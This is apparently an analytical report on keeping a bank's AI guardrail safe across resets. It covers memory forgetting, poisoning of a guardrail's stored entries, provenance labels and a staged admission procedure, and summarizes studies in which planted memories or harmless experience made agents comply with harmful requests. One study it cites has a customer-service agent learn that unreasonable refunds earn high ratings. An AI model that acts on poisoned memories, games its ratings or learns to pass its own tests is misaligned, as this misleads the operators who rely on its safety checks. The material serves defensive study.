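ReasoningBank's losses show how an agent can fail to use knowledge that is still in its memory. In the stream where the correct use of the tools changed, the first group of tasks left out necessary details, so the agent had to ask the user for them. The second group supplied every detail, so asking was a mistake. Requests in the two groups used almost the same words. After the agent had learned both groups, it retrieved an entry from the second, with the opposite lesson, for 52% of the test tasks from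 the first. Requiring a minimum similarity for retrieval wouldn't have helped, because requests were as similar across the two groups as within them.

Retrieval worked much better when the groups had little in common. In the stream that moved between science experiments, tools and databases, ReasoningBank showed no forgetting. Once the correct group had entries, it never retrieved one from another group.

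A guardrail usually faces the harder case, because attackers try to make their messages look like ordinary ones. The bank's memory might contain one entry about commands hidden in encoded strings and another about harmless log files full of such strings. If the guardrail retrieved only the second entry, it would let the attack through even though the first was still in memory. Membrane reduces this risk by describing both the harmful and harmless cases in one entry and retrieving several entries. But its test with withheld attack methods scored only the new attack, so it doesn't show whether older entries kept working as the memory grew.

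### When old entries disappear

Some memory systems delete or rewrite old entries. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "capability erosion" for cases in which adapting to new tasks makes an agent worse at old ones. In one experiment, two language models with fixed weights kept notes on how to solve mathematics problems. After they updated their notes using only 30 geometry problems, their average accuracy on earlier topics fell slightly, from 83.9% to 81.6%. When notes that had repeatedly proved useful were protected, accuracy fell only to 83.3%.

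This protection could work badly for a defender, because a note about a rare attack has few chances to prove useful. Another of their experiments limited an agent to 30 stored skills and deleted the least used when full. A guardrail that did this would discard its defence against an attack that had not been seen for months, like the Black Swan flaws GreyNoise describes. The bank should rank entries for deletion by expected damage, and move unused ones to its attack archive instead of destroying them.

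### Rewriting the rest of the harness

Forgetting can be much worse when an agent rewrites instructions that apply to every task. In one of Chen and colleagues' streams, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice, totaling 3,386 characters, into one section of 1,034. A 4-point gain on one group of database tasks had disappeared by the end of the stream. Mixing the groups together cut GEPA's final gain on that stream from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the lessons still had to share limited space in one prompt. Replay, which protects old lessons in a network's weights, may therefore do little for a shared prompt.

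*Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports an extreme case of harness-level forgetting. After agents adapted their harnesses to one collection of programming tasks and then to another, they could solve almost none of the tasks in the first. The losses were large in nearly every order the researchers tried, and they seemed worse when the two kinds of task had less in common. ReasoningBank, by contrast, forgot least when tasks were very different, probably because unrelated entries can coexist in a memory, whereas instructions in a shared harness affect every task.

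An operator can also cause forgetting by changing the harness. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) measured losses of up to 5.3% when the tools changed, 4.0% when the skills changed and 34.7% when the set of other agents available for delegation changed. So the bank should retest its guardrail after upgrading the system around it, even if the guardrail has learned nothing new.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that forgetting in self-improving agents is infrequent but occasionally severe, so average losses can be misleading. With one method, SkillOpt, agents forgot less often than with the baseline method but had the largest average loss, because they lost so much when they did forget.

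Some sudden losses come from software faults rather than forgetting. In *SEAGym* (2026), one update left an agent able to solve only 6 of 80 tasks it had trained on, mainly because a programming error put messages to the model in the wrong order. For a fault like this, the bank needs to restore only the control code, and the guardrail can keep everything in its memory.

Testing each update on old cases before using it prevents many of these losses, as it did in Kang and colleagues' household tasks. The program that proposes changes in their system has no access to the old cases, so it can't tailor its changes to them. But two simpler methods that mainly retrieved past experience showed even less forgetting (under 2%, compared with 2.64% for their system), and one of them reached nearly the same final success rate (60.68%, compared with 61.74%). Keeping lessons as separate entries may therefore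 prevent about as much forgetting as testing changes to the whole harness.

### Finding out why a stored defence failed

After every change to its memory or harness, the bank can rerun its archived attacks and their harmless counterparts. If an attack that the guardrail used to catch now gets through, the bank can trace it through the system:

| What the bank finds | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- |
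| The entry is missing or has changed | Restore that entry from a backup |
| The entry exists, but retrieval brought up others | Combine conflicting entries or retrieve more of them |
| Retrieval found the entry, but the filter removed it | Loosen the filter or clarify the entry |
| The guard read the entry and still passed the attack | Rewrite the entry, use a stronger model or block the attack by other means |

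None of these remedies requires a full reset, and the first three don't involve the model's weights. If a guardrail stores its threat knowledge in its weights instead, the bank can see that it has stopped catching an attack but can't trace how that knowledge was lost.

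## Deciding what may return after a reset

An external memory makes it easy to carry threat knowledge across a reset, but it also carries over everything else the guardrail has written there. A guardrail's behaviour depends on both its weights and its memory, so if the bank restores the January weights and then reconnects the June memory, it may bring back the laxness that the reset was supposed to remove.

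*Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026), a paper on robots that turn experience into stored facts, makes the general point that a lesson strong enough to change what an agent does is also strong enough to count as drift. The bank's memory may hold both an entry about commands in white text and an instruction for the guardrail to trust business customers, and the bank wants to restore only the first.

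### Unsafe behaviour that comes from memory alone

The clearest example is a coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested after it had distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Its weights were unchanged. An operator who restored the agent with an empty memory would therefore get the earlier figures, but giving the old memory back would bring back the later ones.

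Shao and colleagues then told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and make its own decisions. Attack success fell only to 13.1%, and refusals recovered only to 66.9%.

Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In another of their experiments, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By the check at round 60, its safety had collapsed. The researchers used only ten test queries at each check, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but based on their logs, that one incident probably caused it.

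*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* makes it harder to blame a few bad entries. The study used two memory systems and seven models with frozen weights, and let the agents gather experience only from harmless tasks. It also checked whether longer prompts alone could explain the results, by replacing the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. These are the attack success rates on harmful web-browsing tasks:

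| Model | No experience | Harmless experience | Extra instructions instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore made the agents less safe. The researchers read through cases that had turned unsafe and found that most of the entries involved described how to complete a task, and none covered when to stop. Retrieving more entries at once made the agents even less safe. A reviewer reading these entries one at a time would probably have approved them all, so the bank has to test how the guardrail behaves with the entries in place.

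Most entries in a guardrail's memory, unlike those in these agents' memories, describe things to block. This helps because such entries are more likely to cause false refusals than laxness. The exceptions are entries that record what staff have let through, and the bank's laxness came from that kind of feedback.

### Planted entries

Attackers can add their own entries to a defender's memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) found that false memories planted through outside material can lie dormant and steer an assistant's later conversations. A guardrail with such an entry could pass every test that doesn't involve the entry's subject.

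Choi and colleagues tested how Membrane, the guardrail with a written memory of attacks, copes with poisoning. One simulated attacker could only influence the feedback from which Membrane learns. Another knew the format of the entries and wrote directly into the memory. Each tried to make the guardrail block harmless requests and, in separate runs, to make it let attacks through. With poisoned entries at a rate of 20%, the results were:

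| Attacker | Harmless requests refused | Attacks let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Influences feedback | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Writes to the memory, entries have full authority | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Writes to the memory, unvetted entries have a tenth of the authority | 10.8% | 2.1% |

To rank entries for retrieval, Membrane multiplies each entry's similarity to the incoming message by a weight called its authority. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and a vetted entry with nothing in common with the message scores about 0.5. An unvetted entry with a weight of 0.1 can't score above 0.1, even if it matches perfectly. Nearly every vetted entry therefore outranks it, and in the tests Membrane never retrieved a poisoned entry at this weight. The same low weight would also keep Membrane from retrieving a genuine lesson about a new attack until somebody vetted it.

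The low figures for attacks let through are encouraging, but they cover only Membrane's chatbot version. A false rule for safe actions might do more damage in the agent version, which has to obey such rules. Choi and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know both the guard's instructions and its memory and who target the part of an entry that describes harmless requests. The results also don't cover an attacker's entry that gets through vetting, which would then have full authority.

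### Recording where entries came from

Lowering the authority of unvetted entries requires a reliable record of each entry's source, or provenance. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested such records in a simulated office assistant that handled payments and reports over 60 sessions. Some documents the assistant read contained false details or instructions, and later requests gave it a chance to act on them. One version had no defence. Another showed the model a label with each memory's source and trust level. A third also enforced rules outside the model, so that an untrusted memory couldn't trigger an action without the user's approval.

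| Planted items that later succeeded | No defence | Labels only | Enforced rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels were enough for four of the models, but an operator can't be sure in advance that they will work on a given model. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better against the first two versions.

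With no attacker present, the enforced rules lowered the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly on its own from between 89% and 100% to 86%. The assistant needed one exchange with the user for each legitimate fact from outside, and then treated the fact as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grew with the number of facts, not the number of requests. The same should apply to the bank, which has to vet each entry only once, however many messages it later affects.

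*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that summarizes its memories can lose the source of a malicious instruction while keeping its effect. Motwani found that merging memories can also cause trusted information to be lost. When the labels-only version merged a user's statement with an outside note, the result took the lower trust level and eventually expired, so careful models asked the user the same question again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate prevented this.

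Good records also make it possible to undo damage. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. None of the planted items that the models had saved stayed in memory when their sources had been recorded, compared with 67% to 93% when they hadn't. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories disappeared at the same time.

A defender can't reject everything that comes from outsiders, because it learned the most from messages that attackers wrote. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that strong penalties for untrusted sources can exclude legitimate evidence, and for the bank they would exclude nearly all of it. The bank's records should therefore show who confirmed each lesson as well as which message prompted it.

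### An admission procedure

The bank can combine these precautions into one procedure:

1. Before the reset, save a copy of the June memory, prompt and skills.
2. Start the January guardrail with only the entries that the bank has already approved, and keep the rest in quarantine.
3. Hold back any entry without a known source, along with any summary that draws on it.
4. Admit descriptions of attacks and of the harmless messages that resemble them. Send anything that would change the guardrail's aims, permissions or trusted users to whoever owns the policy.
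5. Test the baseline with and without each batch of entries, on threats and on values.
6. Release the batch to a small share of traffic before releasing it to everyone.
7. Keep the previous memory ready to restore.

Testing before release matters because later deletion may not repair the damage. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write reusable skills during five rounds of command-line tasks. When it kept every skill, its success rate rose from 48% to 62% by the third round, then fell to 50% by the fifth. Deleting eight harmful skills raised it only to 52%, because the agent had seen them while writing later skills, which copied the same mistakes. Also deleting every skill derived from those eight recovered just over half of the loss.

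The researchers' claim that this damage is irreversible applies to deleting entries one by one. The weights never changed, so restoring a saved copy of the third-round skills should have brought back roughly the third-round performance, though everything learned since would have been lost. The procedure therefore begins with a snapshot. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise recommends pairing the memory that an agent can change with a log that it can't.

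Shang and colleagues got much better results by testing skills, first singly and then in combination, before the agent could use them. The agent's success rate was 72% with 37 skills, compared with 50% with 179. Skipping the combined test lowered the success rate by 8 points, because some skills that were harmless alone gave conflicting advice together. The experiment used only 50 tasks, the same ones the skills came from, and it measured success rather than safety, so an operator would need to add tests of values.

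Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, give a more exact rule for each lesson. Their system applies the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three sets of cases: ones where it should help, similar-looking ones designed to expose overgeneralisation, and old ones that the agent already handles. It keeps the lesson only if

average gain ≥ η, failure rate on the look-alikes ≤ δ, and average loss on old cases ≤ β,

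where the operator chooses the three limits. If a useful lesson fails only in some identifiable situations, the system narrows it once and tests it again. For the guarantees that Tang and colleagues derive, the final test has to use fresh cases, since a lesson adjusted to fit the first set would look better on that set than it really is.

Even with this test, 3.6% of the updates the system kept were harmful. At that rate, 100 entries admitted to the bank's memory would include three or four harmful ones. The test also needs a trustworthy way to score each case, which for the bank means labels that don't come from the hurried staff.

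### One batch from quarantine to release

Suppose the guardrail had kept its lessons in an external memory since January, and the bank has quarantined 40 entries about the spring's three new attacks. The numbers are again invented.

Four entries have no recorded source, and two more are summaries based on them, so the bank holds back all six. Another five contain guidance on whom the guardrail should trust rather than descriptions of attacks. One example is trusting statements from business customers because staff usually approve them. These five go to the policy's owners, which leaves 29 entries.

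The bank tests the January guardrail with and without them on 200 attacks of each type, 5,000 harmless messages and 300 value cases. Each value case pairs a request near the guardrail's limits with the verdict the bank approved in January.

| Test | January alone | With 29 entries | With 28, after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White text caught | 10% | 90% | 88% |
| Split requests caught | 30% | 70% | 70% |
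| Encoded commands caught | 5% | 85% | 80% |
| Older jailbreaks caught | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| Harmless messages blocked | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Value cases with the approved verdict | 300 | 291 | 300 |

The 29 entries fail because they weaken an old defence and change nine approved verdicts. The bank tests smaller groups and traces most of these problems to two entries. One describes fictional requests as usually harmless, and the bank removes it. The other treats any encoded string as an attack, so the bank narrows it to strings that contain instructions. The last column shows the results on fresh cases.

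All 300 value cases now match, but this doesn't prove the batch is free of drift. If the batch changed 1% of verdicts on cases like these, a test of 300 would miss it about one time in 20. A planted entry on a subject the cases don't cover could also pass, so the bank checked sources before testing.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) relays a recommendation to test a new version on replayed cases, then in a sandbox, then in a small live trial, followed by independent review and wider use, with criteria for rolling back. The bank lets the new version judge a day's traffic without acting on its verdicts, then gives it 5% of live traffic for two days. That is about 333 harmless messages, of which it should block about three. If it blocked a third of them, as the poisoned Membrane did, the bank would see more than 100 refusals and withdraw the batch at once. But the bank expects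 only 0.1 white-text attacks during the trial, so the trial can reveal many false refusals but almost nothing about missed attacks.

Afterwards, the bank keeps the test cases with the entries. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) proposes this for agents' skills. Each skill has its own tests, which the system reruns whenever it edits the skill.

### What the delay costs

By the bank's earlier estimates of attempts and damage, adding the 28 entries to the January guardrail saves about $62,000 a month compared with using that guardrail alone. It also saves about $10,000 a month compared with the June guardrail, because the bank keeps most of the new defences but is no longer lax towards older jailbreaks.

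However, the tests and the staged release take five days. If the bank had admitted the 29 entries untested, they would have saved about $55,000 a month from the first day, despite their faults. Waiting therefore costs about $9,200. The repaired batch saves roughly $7,000 a month more than the untested one would, so making up that loss takes 39 days. If the bank resets every 20 days and reviews everything afresh each time, strict admission loses money by this count.

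The count leaves out the nine changed verdicts, which are hard to value, and the chance of a planted entry. It also covers only full admission and no admission. During the review, the bank could instead run the guardrail both with and without the quarantined entries, and send a message to a person if only the version with them would block it. The entries could then flag messages but never let any through. The 29 entries would add about 20 harmless messages a day to the queue, and the bank would have most of its protection against white text on the first day.

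This stopgap depends on careful human review. In Motwani's simulation, planted items never succeeded on Llama under the enforced rules if the user rejected every bad approval request, but 15% succeeded if the user approved half of them. Poisoned entries could also swamp the reviewers with false alarms. An increase as large as Membrane's would send the bank about 700 extra messages a day, so the bank should suspend any entry that raises far more alarms than expected.

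The bank can move quickly with narrow entries that only add a reason to block, starting with white text, and take its time over anything that adds a reason to pass. Customers will soon complain if an entry makes the guardrail too strict, but attackers who benefit from an entry that makes it too lax won't report the problem. Automation also saves time. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a production system with regression checks, staged release and rollback in which a full cycle takes hours to days.

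### Renewing the baseline

Reviewing the same entries after every reset would waste effort, and each reset takes more work as the baseline ages. Once a batch of entries has worked well for a while, the bank can seal it with the January weights, prompt and code as a new baseline. Later resets would then restore the white-text defence automatically.

This also makes mistakes more permanent. A bad entry does no harm in quarantine and lasts only until the next reset in the live memory, but if it is in the baseline, every reset restores it. Small changes could also add up if the bank compared each new baseline only with the previous one, as they could under Sangfor's release rule. The bank should instead compare every new baseline with the verdicts approved in January, change those verdicts only by an explicit decision, and keep the older baselines in case it has to go back further.

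The bank might prefer to train the lessons into the weights, since Membrane's lookups are slow. But people could then no longer read what they were approving, and the training data might carry more than the lessons. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a language model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training another model on the paraphrases raised that model's preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the text expressed dislike of the animal, so reading the paraphrases wouldn't have revealed the problem. If the lax June guardrail wrote the training examples for its successor, the successor might pick up some of its laxness in the same way.

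The risk may be small. In related experiments, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*) found that the effect depended on the size of the low-rank adapter and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. In one case, the trained model named wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt, compared with 9% before training. However, a guardrail normally has the same instructions in training and in service, so the bank can't rely on a change of context to protect it. The experiments also didn't test whether laxness spreads in the same way as a preference for wolves. The bank can largely avoid the risk by having people label real attacks, or by generating examples with a model other than the June guardrail.

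### When an approval runs out

Each renewal needs a new approval, and a guardrail whose last approval was long ago may need one too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation of a system that learns in deployment becomes less reliable over time. In one of its examples, which resembles the bank's problem, users who object to a refusal often turn out to have good reasons, so a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, even without an attack.

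The Initiative applies this argument to changing weights and sets memory aside as easier to correct. The experiments on agents with frozen weights suggest that this exception is too broad, since the coding agent's approval would have been badly out of date after three rounds of software repairs. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* leaves a similar gap, because its robots keep a fixed identity certificate for operators, insurers and auditors while they accumulate facts, and the paper acknowledges that their planning can drift over the years. An approval that covers only a guardrail's weights would remain formally valid even after the guardrail's memory had made it lax.

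The Initiative proposes limiting how far a system may move from its evaluated state, re-evaluating it automatically if it exceeds those limits, and logging what it has learned. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, but says the tools for this don't exist yet. With more frequent testing, a system that learns from its tests may learn to pass them. The bank can avoid this by testing frozen copies and keeping the test cases out of the guardrail's memory.

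The bank could limit its approval to one exact combination of weights, prompt, code and memory. The approval could expire after three months, or sooner if the guardrail gave a different verdict on any value case. Adding a tested batch would extend the approval to the new combination without restarting the three-month period.
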